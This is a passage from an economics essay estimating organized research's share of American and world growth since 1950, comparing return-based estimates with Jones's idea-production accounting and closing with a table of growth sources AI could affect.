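where g is the growth rate of output per person, r is the discount rate and x/y is research spending as a share of output. With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and research at 2.7 percent of GDP, each dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefits. The annual return is 1.8 / 2.7, or 67 percent.

This calculation includes failed projects and every kind of spillover within the country, since all of them affect GDP. But it assumes that research causes all growth in output per person, so it can't be evidence for that claim. If research contributed only Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points of growth, the same formula would give a return of 15 percent.

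One can instead calculate research's share of growth from an independent estimate of the return. A 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used changes in tax incentives to estimate the return on private research, including spillovers, at 55 percent. Private research has averaged about 1.5 percent of GDP. If its results never became obsolete, it would add 55 percent of 1.5 percent, or 0.8 points a year, to growth, compared with the 0.33 points in the table. Much of the disagreement about research's contribution is about how long its results last. Jones and Summers treat them as permanent, because even an obsolete invention was a step toward the one that replaced it.

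Because of the same difference, the 171 percent return that Fieldhouse and Mertens prefer for public research is closer to 67 percent than it seems. The return they estimate shrinks each year as the research loses value. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a dollar spent produces $7.43 of benefits by their estimate and $9.50 by Jones and Summers's.

Jones and Summers then adjust their baseline. If research takes ten years to pay off, the annual return falls from 67 to 16 percent, and the benefit per dollar from $13.30 to $8.10. If new technology is useful only when firms build it into new equipment, the cost of that equipment counts as well, which lowers the benefit to between $4.00 and $5.30. They settle on about $5 per dollar as a conservative figure. They argue that research is a good investment under almost any assumption. This holds up even if research causes only half of growth, but it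 is much less useful for identifying which half.

### Why the estimate could be too low

The benefits of research cross borders, but a calculation based on American output counts only the domestic ones. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of funding changes to study productivity in 69 other economies between 1980 and 2019. After an American funding increase, TFP in those economies rose for more than a decade, mostly outside the OECD. By a rough calculation, the worldwide return on nondefense research is about twice the domestic return, so a calculation based on American output leaves out about half of the benefit. American spending data also leave out research in countries such as Germany and Japan, which contributes to American growth.

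Estimates can also miss benefits that take a long time to appear. Jones and Summers cite a study that found a lag of about 20 years between academic research and productivity growth in the industries that use it. TFP was still rising at the end of Fieldhouse and Mertens's 15-year window, so some of the gains from basic research probably came later.

Some benefits never enter GDP. The Boskin Commission, which reviewed American price statistics in 1996, concluded that consumer prices had risen 1.1 points a year less than the official index showed, largely because the index missed new and better goods. Statisticians have since fixed part of the problem, and a 1999 estimate put the remaining bias at 0.65 points, close to De Long's allowance of 0.7 for new goods. If GDP growth were understated by 0.65 points and research accounted for all of it, Erdil and Barnett's estimate of research's share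 would rise from 21 to 41 percent. Research doesn't account for all of it, since a new restaurant or a better-designed chair also counts as a new good, but the adjustment could easily be larger than any individual entry in the table.

Health is probably the largest omission. About 30 percent of American research spending goes to medicine and health, but GDP does not count the value of living longer. Research that produces a vaccine that saves retired people therefore appears to have almost no return in output statistics. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that longer lives were worth more to Americans each year than the measured growth in their consumption.

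Official surveys also miss some innovative work. Until 2016, the American surveys excluded businesses with fewer than five employees, but those businesses spent only $4.8 billion a year on research. Venture capital, which pays for much of the experimentation at new companies, has averaged less than 0.3 percent of GDP since 1995. The larger gap is inside established firms. In a 2016 survey covering 28 countries, mostly in Europe, firms reported that research made up only 55 percent of their innovation spending, and most of the rest went to equipment and software.

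### Why it could be too high

Companies often duplicate each other's research. If two drug makers develop nearly identical medicines, the second company takes most of its sales from the first, and patients gain little. A study of the second company's profits would still find a good return on its research. When patents let a firm charge high prices, part of the measured return is likewise a transfer, in this case from customers.

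These problems affect the Bureau's 30 percent more than they affect the estimates for the whole economy. Gains that one firm makes at another's expense cancel out in GDP, so Fieldhouse and Mertens's results already exclude them, but the Bureau took its 30 percent partly from studies of single firms and projects. As Jones and Summers point out, researchers who study particular technologies also tend to choose famous successes. Success depends a good deal on luck. At one venture capital firm that Jones and Summers describe, the scores partners gave new companies before investing had almost no relation to the later returns.

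Another concern in the Bureau's technical note is that adding public and private research together can count the same growth twice. If a university discovers a gene and a company turns the discovery into a drug, the research of each has a high return when measured alone, because each needed the other. Fieldhouse and Mertens find some of this overlap, since each additional dollar of nondefense research capital came with up to 20 cents of additional private research capital. Their estimate barely changes when they assume that private research is up to three times as productive as standard accounts suggest, so the double counting seems to be small.

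The omissions look larger than the overstatements, at least if the aim is to measure what research does for people's lives. This is less clear for measured output, because better measurement of health and new goods would raise total growth as well as research's contribution, and wouldn't explain any more of the growth already in the statistics.

### Growth without a research budget

Spillovers from private research and the effects of public research together explain about 0.4 percentage points of American TFP growth, which has averaged 0.9 percent a year since 1987. The other half-point has many sources, of which public infrastructure is the easiest to measure. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that roads, schools and water systems added 0.19 points a year in 1990–2009 and 0.09 in 2010–2021. Public research added about as much in the earlier period and twice as much in the later one.

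Workers also get better at a job by doing it. The classic case is the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where productivity rose year after year with no formal investment. Aircraft factories in the 1930s likewise needed fewer hours for each additional plane. One could argue that research made the aircraft factories' learning possible, since it began only after someone had designed a new plane. That argument is weaker for a steel mill or a hotel that keeps improving with old technology.

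Better management and the shift of workers and capital to better-run firms need even less research. No survey measures the gains from these changes directly, so economists usually attribute to them whatever growth is left after subtracting all other contributions. An error in the estimated return on research therefore causes an equal and opposite error in the estimate of these gains.

Firms also pay for many kinds of knowledge that official statistics don't count as research, such as product designs, software, staff training and brands. Economists call these intangible capital. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) estimate that investment in software, research, design, marketing and other business processes is 10 to 15 percent of GDP in some economies, four or five times what the United States spends on research alone. They attribute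 half of the 2 percent annual growth in American output per hour between 2017 and 2024 to software and research on software. This includes both improvements in producing software and other firms' increased use of it.

Software plays a smaller role in the official accounts. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, capital deepening in software and other non-research intangibles added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1987–2024, and 0.4 points in 2024. Research capital added 0.1 points a year over the full period. The figures leave out productivity gains within the software industry, which may explain part of the gap.

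Whether work counts as software or research depends partly on accounting rules. When firms do research for their own software, the Bureau now counts it as research, but it used to count it as software. An airline's work on a new booking system might therefore count as research, software or both, and its contribution to growth can move between categories even if the programmers do the same work. If all of the growth that Bontadini and colleagues attribute to software counted as the contribution of organized research, research would account for at least half of recent American growth in output per hour, more than double Erdil and Barnett's figure of one fifth.

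## Estimating research's contribution from models of idea production

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who wrote *The Facts of Economic Growth*, starts with total growth, subtracts everything he can trace to another source, such as schooling, and attributes the rest to research. He finds that research accounts for about half of the growth in US output per person. Erdil and Barnett estimated one fifth by starting with research spending and calculating how much growth it produced.

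### The idea production function

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Giving a million workers computers takes a million computers, but a programmer has to write the spreadsheet software only once. Output per person therefore depends on capital per person and the total stock of ideas, rather than ideas per person. The economist Paul Romer built this into growth theory in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

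Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses a model with two main equations. The first describes the production of goods:

Y = A^σ × L

Y is output, L is the number of people making goods, and A is now the stock of ideas. The second is the idea production function, which gives the growth rate of that stock:

g(A) = R^λ × A^(–β)

R is the number of researchers. The three exponents have the following meanings:

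- σ is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent.
- λ measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make the stock grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, researchers often discover the same things, and doubling their number raises the growth rate by only 41 percent.
- β measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder. If β is 3 and λ is 1, each doubling of the stock means that it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

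If β were zero, more researchers would produce faster growth. But American research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. (The OECD explains that economists calculate this "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by scientists' wages, not by counting people.) With λ at 1, the figures for the whole economy imply a β of about 3.

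Jones and three co-authors found the same pattern in individual technologies, but β varied widely between them. Doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as much research in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density rose by a factor of several hundred thousand over that period, so each doubling made the next only a little harder, and β is only 0.2. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7.

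For ideas to grow at a constant rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so

λ g(R) = β g(A)

If the share of people making goods is roughly constant, output per person grows σ times as fast as ideas. Writing y for output per person and combining the two relationships gives

g(y) = (λσ/β) × g(R) = γ g(R)

The single number γ replaces the three exponents. In the long run, the share of people doing research has to stop rising, because it can't exceed 100 percent. The number of researchers then grows only as fast as the population, at rate n, and

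g(y) = γ n

Long-run growth in income per person is therefore proportional to population growth. Economists call this a semi-endogenous model because growth comes from research that people choose to do, but their choices don't affect the long-run growth rate. The relevant population is that of all countries producing new ideas, since a country like Luxembourg also uses inventions from elsewhere.

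### Accounting for 2 percent growth

US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950. Jones divides that growth as follows:

| Source | Points a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital-output ratio | 0 | The ratio has been steady |
| Education | 0.5 | Nearly one more year of schooling per decade, each worth 5 to 7 percent more output |
| Employment share | 0.2 | The share of people with jobs rose from about 55 to 62 percent |
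| Less misallocation | 0.3 | Discrimination kept fewer people out of jobs that suited them |
| Research intensity | 0.7 | Growth of 2 percent a year in researchers' share of workers, times γ |
| Population | 0.3 | Labor force growth of 1 percent a year, times γ |

The last three rows add up to TFP growth of 1.3 percent under the capital-output convention, or about 0.9 percent under Solow's.

The misallocation figure comes from research on talent. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) reports that white men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 but 60 percent in 2010. Jones and his co-authors had earlier estimated that better use of talent added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Evidence from factories, by contrast, suggests that the allocation of capital and labor has worsened, although at least two thirds of that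 apparent decline may be measurement error.

Jones attributes the remaining 1.0 point after misallocation to new ideas, so research accounts for 1.0 of the 2.0 points. This includes the 0.3 points in the population row, because a growing population supplies more researchers even when their share of the workforce stays the same.

Earlier estimates of research's contribution are even larger. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) counted scientists and engineers in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain. Their number grew 4.8 percent a year from 1950 to 1993, while total employment in those countries grew 1.2 percent. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones 2014) extended the accounting to 2007.

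| Points a year | Jones, per hour, 1950–93 | Fernald and Jones, per hour, 1950–2007 | Jones, per person, since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and other skills | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Employment share | – | – | 0.2 |
| Less misallocation | – | – | 0.3 |
| Research intensity | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Population | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Research in total | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Value of γ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

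Fernald and Jones attribute 58 percent of growth in output per hour to rising research intensity alone. They put research's contribution at 1.6 percentage points, and Jones later put it at 1.0 without any new evidence about research. Most of the difference comes from what he subtracted first. He took out 0.3 points for misallocation, which the earlier estimate had left in, 0.2 for the rising employment share, which isn't part of growth per hour, and 0.1 more for education than the earlier estimate had.

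### What the accounting assumes

Jones calls his 2022 version a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its strongest assumption is that researchers deserve credit for the entire remainder, including any gains from practice on the job and better management. Like Jones and Summers's calculation, it assumes that research caused this growth, so it can't be evidence that research did.

The 2002 paper compares Jones's result, 1.3 points a year, with estimates from research spending. Studies had found returns on research of 20 to 50 percent or more, and the United States spent 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP on it. If old research never loses its value, multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.4 to 1.25 points a year. Including induced investment raises the range to 0.6 to 1.9 points. Jones's estimate falls within that range, but this is weak confirmation because the range is wide and ignores obsolescence.

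The split between research intensity and population depends on γ, which Jones set at one third in 2022. He had one number, the 1.0 point from ideas, and two unknowns, γ and the growth of research intensity. Other values of γ fit equally well:

| γ | Population | Research intensity | Implied growth in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0% a year |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.0% a year |
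| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0% a year |
| 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.1% a year |

(Contributions are in percentage points a year, with labor force growth at 1 percent.)

The head counts in the two earlier papers grew by 4.2 to 4.8 percent a year, which would put γ between 0.21 and 0.24. Jones (2021), the working-paper version of the 2022 article, cites two studies with much higher estimates. One, on East Germans who resettled in West Germany after the Second World War, puts γ at 0.89. The other, on European immigration to the United States, puts it between 0.7 and 1.3. Jones suspects that these studies overstate γ, because a region that gains people may also draw business away from its neighbors. If γ were 1.3, population would account for more than all the growth from ideas.

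Head counts of researchers are also incomplete. They usually leave out the founders of new firms, whose work Jones thinks should arguably count as research. The American definition requires the equivalent of a four-year degree in science or engineering, so it probably excluded the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. Most measured research takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers. Research has also become more formal. If a firm's engineers always improved its machines but were only called researchers from 1970, the count rises that year even though the amount of research doesn't. Correcting for this would lower the growth of research intensity and raise γ, which would give more of the credit to population.

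Ekerdt's *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* attributes at least 77 percent of idea growth since the early 1960s to inputs other than labor, such as laboratories and computers. These inputs have grown much faster than the research workforce. They are still part of organized research, so the finding doesn't reduce research's total contribution, but it makes it doubtful that the number of researchers explains most of the growth in ideas.

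### People as workers and as researchers

Population growth raises world output in two ways. Extra people produce more by working, an effect covered in the earlier split between population and output per person. Some of them also become researchers, and their discoveries raise everyone else's output. With γ at one third, population growth of 1 percent a year eventually adds 1.33 percentage points to annual output growth, one point from the additional workers and a third of a point from the additional ideas.

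The second effect is modest. Doubling the population of the idea-producing countries, with the same share of people in research, would eventually raise output per person by 26 percent. The effect does not show up in comparisons between countries, where faster population growth usually goes with slower growth in income per person. A country with more children has to spread its capital over more workers, but it shares its inventions with everyone else, so the benefit of additional researchers appears in world growth.

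Better schooling can't easily replace population growth in the model. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, moving from 16 years to 20 raises productivity only once. Further growth would require 24 years, then 28. Human capital could grow forever only if people whose parents were twice as educated learned twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that.

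A shrinking population would have a more drastic effect. If the number of researchers falls at a steady rate, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. Suppose that ideas are growing 1 percent a year, β is 3 and λ is 1, and the number of researchers begins to fall by 1 percent a year. The stock would level off about 59 percent above where it was when the decline began. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome, after a 2019 book on falling birth rates.

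### Why most of this growth is temporary

A one-time increase in the share of people doing research raises growth for a while and leaves output permanently higher, but growth eventually returns to γn. The same is true of increases in schooling and employment and of reductions in misallocation. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), too, the allocation of resources to research affects the level of output, while sustained growth depends on population. Of the 2.0 points of growth in Jones's accounting, only the 0.3 from population can continue indefinitely, and the other 1.7 are transitional.

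Yet American growth has been very steady. A transition usually looks like a gradual slowdown, because the effect of each increase in schooling or research intensity fades over time. Jones's explanation is that both kept rising year after year, and together they held growth at a constant rate above its long-run level.

Researchers are about 1 percent of workers in rich countries, so research intensity could grow 2 percent a year for more than two centuries before every worker was a researcher. Worldwide, one or two people in a thousand do research. Jones estimates that drawing researchers from China, India and other developing countries could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over the next century. But educational attainment has already leveled off among recent generations of Americans, and growth in research employment has slowed. Between 1981–2003 and 2003–2018, it fell from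 3.4 to 2.1 percent a year in the United States and from 4.1 to 2.8 percent in the OECD countries as a group.

If research intensity stopped rising tomorrow, growth wouldn't drop at once, because there would be as many researchers as the day before. They would fall behind slowly as ideas became harder to find. The time needed for growth in ideas to fall halfway from its initial rate, g₀, to its long-run rate, g\*, is

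t = [1 / (β g\*)] × ln[(g₀ + g\*) / g₀]

Jones calculates these half-lives for a long-run rate of 1 percent:

| β | Starting from 2% growth | Starting from 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 years | 112 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

The table doesn't match his growth accounting, where ideas grow 1 percent a year now and 0.33 percent in the long run. With those rates and a β of 3, half the gap between them closes in 29 years. Growth in ideas would fall from 1 percent to 0.84 percent after ten years, 0.69 after 25, 0.56 after 50 and 0.44 after a century. If λ is 0.5 and γ stays at one third, the decline takes twice as long. So even if Jones is right about the distant future, a forecast for the next decade or two should include most of the current growth from ideas.

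The 2002 paper runs the same experiment on the past, assuming that research intensity had stopped rising in 1950. With γ at 0.2, productivity fifty years later would have been 17 to 32 percent below its trend, depending on λ. Growth would have been about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points lower per year. For the same γ, the accounting attributes a larger amount, 1.2 points, to idea growth above its long-run rate, because it compares actual growth with a long-run rate that the economy would have taken many decades to reach.

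Once every transition had ended, US output per person would grow 0.33 percent a year. With population growth of 1 percent, total output would double every 52 years, compared with every 23 years at postwar rates.

### The case that growth needs only a constant research share

Other economists explain the same data without a permanent role for population growth. In their models, a larger economy has more kinds of products, and research spreads out over all of them. Ten times as many researchers working on ten times as many products improve each one no faster than before. If Q is the number of products and c is a constant,

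g(A) = c × (R/Q)^λ

The number of products grows in proportion to the economy, so growth depends on the share of resources that goes to research. A constant share sustains constant growth, and a permanently higher share raises growth forever. On this view, the 1.0 percentage point of growth that Jones attributes to ideas would not fade when research intensity leveled off.

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested the two theories on American data. The growth rate of the research workforce had fallen by more than two thirds since 1953, with no dramatic fall in TFP growth. The share of GDP spent on research had stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent every year from 1957 to 2000, and their theory requires a stable share for steady growth. When they fitted both models to earlier data and forecast later productivity, Jones's model kept predicting a slowdown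 that did not happen.

Jones replies that improvements get harder within single products too. Chip makers needed 18 times as much research to keep improving the same product at the same rate, and the growing variety of other goods can't explain that. The rival models also require the number of products to grow at exactly the same rate as the economy. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers per product rises and growth accelerates. Jones's model relies on steady population growth, but that assumption has some basis, since people reproduce roughly in proportion to their numbers.

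The slowdown also happened. In the American private business sector, TFP growth fell from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent in 2003–2022, and in manufacturing it fell from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. Meanwhile, investment in research, software and entertainment rose to more than 6 percent of GDP. If growth depended on the share devoted to ideas, it should have sped up. This favors Jones, though the slowdown could have other causes.

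### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

A newer criticism concerns how Jones and his co-authors measure ideas, which they infer from productivity. If productivity slows while research grows, they conclude that ideas have become harder to find, and they can match any such pattern by choosing a suitable β. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead, using census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose over the period. A firm that spent 1 percent more on research obtained 0.26 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48 percent more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken.

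To check whether firms were simply patenting more trivial inventions, Fort and colleagues looked separately at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The number of breakthrough patents per research dollar also rose. But patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and their estimates don't establish cause and effect.

The findings damage Jones's model less than the title suggests. Suppose productivity rises 1 percent for every 6 percent increase in the stock of patents. A β of 3 for productivity then corresponds to a β of 0.5 for patents. Each researcher would produce more patents as the stock grew, yet steady productivity growth would still require ever more researchers. Fort and colleagues are right that this would be a poor reason to say that ideas are getting harder to find. But the accounting would not change, because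 it depends only on how research relates to productivity.

Research plays a smaller role in Fort and colleagues' own breakdown. Growth in firms' patents predicts just over a quarter of patenting firms' total sales growth between 1977 and 2017. That share includes only the benefit to the firm that owns the patent, and gains to other firms are counted in the remainder. They suspect those gains have shrunk, perhaps because leading firms have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas.

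An essay in the magazine Asterisk on the dispute blames markets, citing evidence that productive firms no longer take customers from unproductive ones as they once did. The problem may extend to research itself. *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?* (Lehr 2025) finds that the distribution of research resources among firms has worsened, and that this contributed to the productivity slowdown.

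Such findings could raise research's share of growth in Jones's accounting, because he attributes to ideas whatever TFP growth remains after accounting for changes in misallocation. He assumed that better allocation had added 0.3 points a year. If worse allocation had instead subtracted 0.3 points, ideas would have contributed 1.6 points to the same TFP growth.

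## Adding up the parts: how much of the doubling time research explains

Organized research probably accounted for between a fifth and a little over a quarter of world economic growth since 1950. Without that contribution, world output would double about every 24 to 26 years instead of every 19. Published estimates support figures from a tenth to nearly a half, partly because they measure different things.

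### The combined estimate

World output grew 3.65 percent a year between 1950 and 2024. Output per person in the United States, the frontier economy, grew about 2 percent a year. The other 1.65 points came from population growth and catch-up. For 1950–2008, weighting countries by output instead of population moved 0.36 points from population growth to catch-up. If the shift was the same size for 1950–2024, population growth contributed 1.24 points and catch-up 0.41.

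Research accounts for 0.4 of the frontier's 2 percentage points of growth in Erdil and Barnett's estimate for Epoch AI, 1.0 in Jones's accounting, and 1.6 in Fernald and Jones's, counting both research intensity and population. The second column below multiplies the 0.4 by 1.5 to include the investment that higher productivity induces.

| Points of annual world growth | Low | Low, with induced capital | Middle | High |
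|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Catch-up | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Frontier: capital deepening | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier: organized research | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Frontier: everything else | 0.93 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Total | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 |

The low column uses Solow's convention for crediting capital, and the others use the capital-output convention with a constant ratio. "Everything else" means education and other skills in the high case. The middle case adds rising employment and better use of talent, and the low cases include better management and practice on the job.

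In the middle case, growth without research is 2.65 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of 26 years.

| Case | Research, points | Share of world growth | Doubling time without it | Share, with part of catch-up | Doubling time without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 11% | 21 years | 16% | 23 years |
| Low, with induced capital | 0.6 | 16% | 23 years | 22% | 24 years |
| Middle | 1.0 | 27% | 26 years | 33% | 28 years |
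| High | 1.6 | 44% | 34 years | 49% | 37 years |

The last two columns also include 46 percent of catch-up as a contribution from past research, using Verma's figure for productivity's share of the narrowing since 2000. This adds 0.19 points in every case, which is too much in the low cases. If most new methods at the frontier come from sources other than research, so do most of the methods that followers copy. Crediting research only in proportion to its share of frontier productivity growth would add about 0.06 points in the low cases.

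### Applying American estimates to the world

These figures are for the United States and cover different periods. Jones's accounting starts in 1950, Fernald and Jones's covers 1950–2007, and the low case covers only 1988–2022. Public research grew much faster before 1988. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that it added 0.48 points a year to American TFP growth in 1947–69, 0.25 in 1970–89 and 0.19 since. The average for 1950–2021 is 0.29 points, compared with 0.2 in the low case.

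The rest shows less sign of change. *The contribution of R&D to productivity growth* (Sveikauskas, 1986) puts research's direct contribution in the postwar decades at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, about what the Bureau of Labor Statistics finds for recent decades. Spillovers from private research in the postwar decades are harder to estimate. If they were also similar to today's, the low case for the whole period rises to about 0.5 points, or 0.7 with induced investment.

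The table is also based on the assumption that frontier ideas raise output equally everywhere. Jones's model describes the world as a whole better than it describes any single country, but most of the ideas came from a few countries. Aslam, Coelli and colleagues (2018) report in a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* that the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain produced about three quarters of internationally filed patents from 1995 to 2014.

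But the effect in emerging economies appears smaller than the 1.0 points a year assumed in the middle case. Using patent citations to trace which industries drew on research from those five countries, Aslam and colleagues estimate that foreign knowledge added 0.4 points a year to labor productivity growth in emerging economies in 1995–2003 and 0.7 points in 2004–14. If emerging economies produce half of world output, using these estimates for them lowers the middle case to between 0.7 and 0.85 points. The 0.7-point estimate for 2004–14 also includes any help that foreign knowledge gave these economies in catching up, so adding it to the middle case would count the same ideas twice.

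The same chapter offers a check on the middle case that doesn't rely on a remainder. Across all the countries studied, domestic and foreign research together explain about 1 percentage point of annual growth in labor productivity, or 60 percent of the total. Most of the industries in the sample are in manufacturing, where firms do most of their research, so the figure for whole economies is probably lower.

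The lowest estimate comes from Comin, who argues in *R&D* that research contributed less than 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. He infers from firms' low spending on research that new inventions can't be worth very much to them. This inference is reasonable for private research but weaker for public research, which nobody funds for profit.

The high case has the least support. It credits research with gains that Jones later traced to better use of talent, and it holds only if almost nothing except education and research raised American productivity. Epoch AI points out in its article that TFP varies between places and periods for many reasons unrelated to research. A range of 0.7 to 1.0 points fits the evidence best.

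### Stopping research, freezing it or adding to it

The doubling times above come from subtraction. They are not estimates of what would happen if research ended, or of what the past would have looked like with less of it.

If the middle case is right and organized research stopped everywhere, little would change at first, because research takes time to reach production. Jones and Summers suggest an average delay of 6.5 years, based on three years for product development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research. World growth would then fall by about 0.67 percentage points, raising the doubling time to 23 years. Once investment had adjusted, growth would be down by the full 1.0 point and the doubling time would be 26 years. Growth would slow later in other countries than in the leading ones. Aslam and colleagues find that when TFP in the leading countries rises by 1 percent, TFP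 in the average industry elsewhere rises by only 0.15 percent within five years.

In the low case, which counts only increases in the research stock, the loss from stopping research depends on whether existing research loses its value simply by aging. If it does, the loss could be about 0.8 points, twice the measured contribution. If its benefits are permanent, as Jones and Summers assume, the loss is the measured 0.4 points. Some knowledge wears out by itself, as when pests adapt to a resistant crop, so the loss is somewhere between the two.

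Now suppose that research had continued but stayed at its 1950 level. In Jones's model, with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of ideas after t years is given by

1/g(t) = 1/g₀ + βt

With an initial rate, g₀, of 1 percent and β at 3, ideas would still have been growing 0.31 percent a year in 2024. Their growth would have averaged 0.53 percent over the 74 years, so freezing research would have lowered growth by about 0.5 points a year instead of 1.0. Output per person in 2024 would have been about 30 percent lower. The same calculation with Fernald and Jones's numbers gives a reduction of 0.9 points instead of 1.6.

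Freezing research has a larger effect in the spending method. After some years, a fixed budget only replaces what has become obsolete, so the stock stops growing and nearly all of the 0.4 points disappear.

| Growth lost, points a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stops | 0.4–0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Research stays at its 1950 level | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The usual comparison exaggerates the disagreement because Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 is close to an estimate of what growth in research added, while Jones's 1.0 estimates what all research added. If both are measured against research frozen at its 1950 level, the low and middle cases are nearly equal, and the highest case is about twice the lowest instead of four times. With research frozen at that level, world output would have doubled every 21 to 25 years.

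"Its 1950 level" could mean either the number of researchers or their share of the workforce. If the share had stayed constant, the number of researchers would still have grown by 1 percent a year along with the workforce, and the loss in the middle case would be only 0.3 points.

A small contribution from research to past growth is compatible with either a very high or an ordinary return on further spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens's preferred estimate of the return on nondefense public research is about 170 percent, so spending an extra 0.1 percent of GDP on it for one year would eventually raise American output by about 0.17 percent. Even that return doesn't imply that past research produced most growth, because the government never bought very much of it. Comin, by contrast, estimates a small contribution from research using a model that implies the United States may already spend the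 right amount on it.

An additional project can also be worth less than the average one. Jones and Summers think the difference is small, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which projects will succeed. General relativity turned out to be essential for satellite navigation, a use no funder could have foreseen. The gap is larger in Jones's model, because of duplication and because ideas get harder to find. With β at 3 and ideas growing 1 percent a year, the benefit of an extra discovery shrinks by 3 percent a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent gain of $1 a year is worth $20 today, while a gain that starts at $1 a year and shrinks by 3 percent a year is worth $12.50.

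### Why the parts need not add up

The rows of the combined table add up to 3.65 because they have to. The effects of removing each source would not.

Suppose that a new process and new machines together raise a factory's output from 100 to 150, but either one alone would raise it only to 110. Removing either one lowers output by 40, so the two losses add up to 80, although the whole gain was 50. Adding the changes one at a time makes their contributions sum to 50, but then each change is credited with 10 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second.

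Moses Abramovitz, who in the 1950s called the unexplained part of growth "some sort of measure of ignorance", thought this problem undermined the standard accounts because they treat the sources of growth as independent. Abramovitz (1993), in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, illustrates this with American history. Between 1855 and 1890, capital per hour worked accounted for two thirds of the growth in output per hour, and TFP grew only 0.36 percent a year. From 1890 to 1927, capital accounted for less than a third, and TFP grew 1.4 percent a year. Abramovitz argues that these figures understate technology's role in the earlier period. The technology of that time was useful only with a great deal of new equipment, so its benefits were counted as capital's contribution. Twentieth-century technology depended more on education and research, so its benefits are now attributed to them.

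Capital also influences technology. Abramovitz cites a 1964 article by Richard Nelson, who showed that when firms invest faster, their equipment is newer on average, so new methods enter production sooner and measured TFP rises. The effect fades once the average age of the equipment stops falling. Hulten's (2009) survey of growth accounting likewise describes fuller accounts in which capital and productivity affect each other.

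The capital-output convention deals with one overlap, the investment that better technology induces, but not with the overlap between research and population growth. Jones's 1.0 point for research includes 0.3 that exists only because a growing population supplied more researchers. If the population had not grown, the world would have lost the 1.24 points in the population row and, in time, those 0.3 points too. Ending research would also have removed the 0.3 points. Each estimate is correct on its own, but adding them counts the 0.3 points twice.

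### Checking a claim about research's share

Anyone who says that research causes some percentage of growth has made several choices, often without stating them.

- Which output? The same 0.4 points are half of American TFP growth, a fifth of the growth in American output per hour, and 11 percent of the growth in world output.
- How does the estimate treat capital? Counting induced investment multiplies research's contribution by about 1.5. A claim that uses this larger figure should not also list the same investment as a separate source of growth.
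- Compared with what? In the middle case, research contributed twice as much relative to having none as it did relative to the 1950 number of researchers. A return on an additional dollar answers neither question.
- Which countries and years? Public research added two and a half times as much to American growth in 1947–69 as it has since 2010. An estimate based on one country's output also leaves out what its research did for everyone else.

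## Which parts of growth AI could change

AI could add to each of the main sources of growth in world output.

| Source of growth | Points a year since 1950 | What AI could supply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.24 | Extra workers | Cost of chips and robots, electricity |
| Frontier capital deepening | 0–0.67 | Computing hardware and software | Diminishing returns |
| Catch-up | 0.41 | Help in adopting known methods | Size of the gap, missing machines and power |
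| Frontier research | 0.4–1.6 | Researchers | Experiments, ideas getting harder to find |

How much a source of growth contributed in the past is a poor guide to what AI could add through it. Official statistics also won't distinguish between AI's roles. For example, a data center that does the work of ten thousand clerks counts as capital, so growth accounting would show capital deepening and a rising capital share of income, with no increase in labor.

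### Workers that an economy can build

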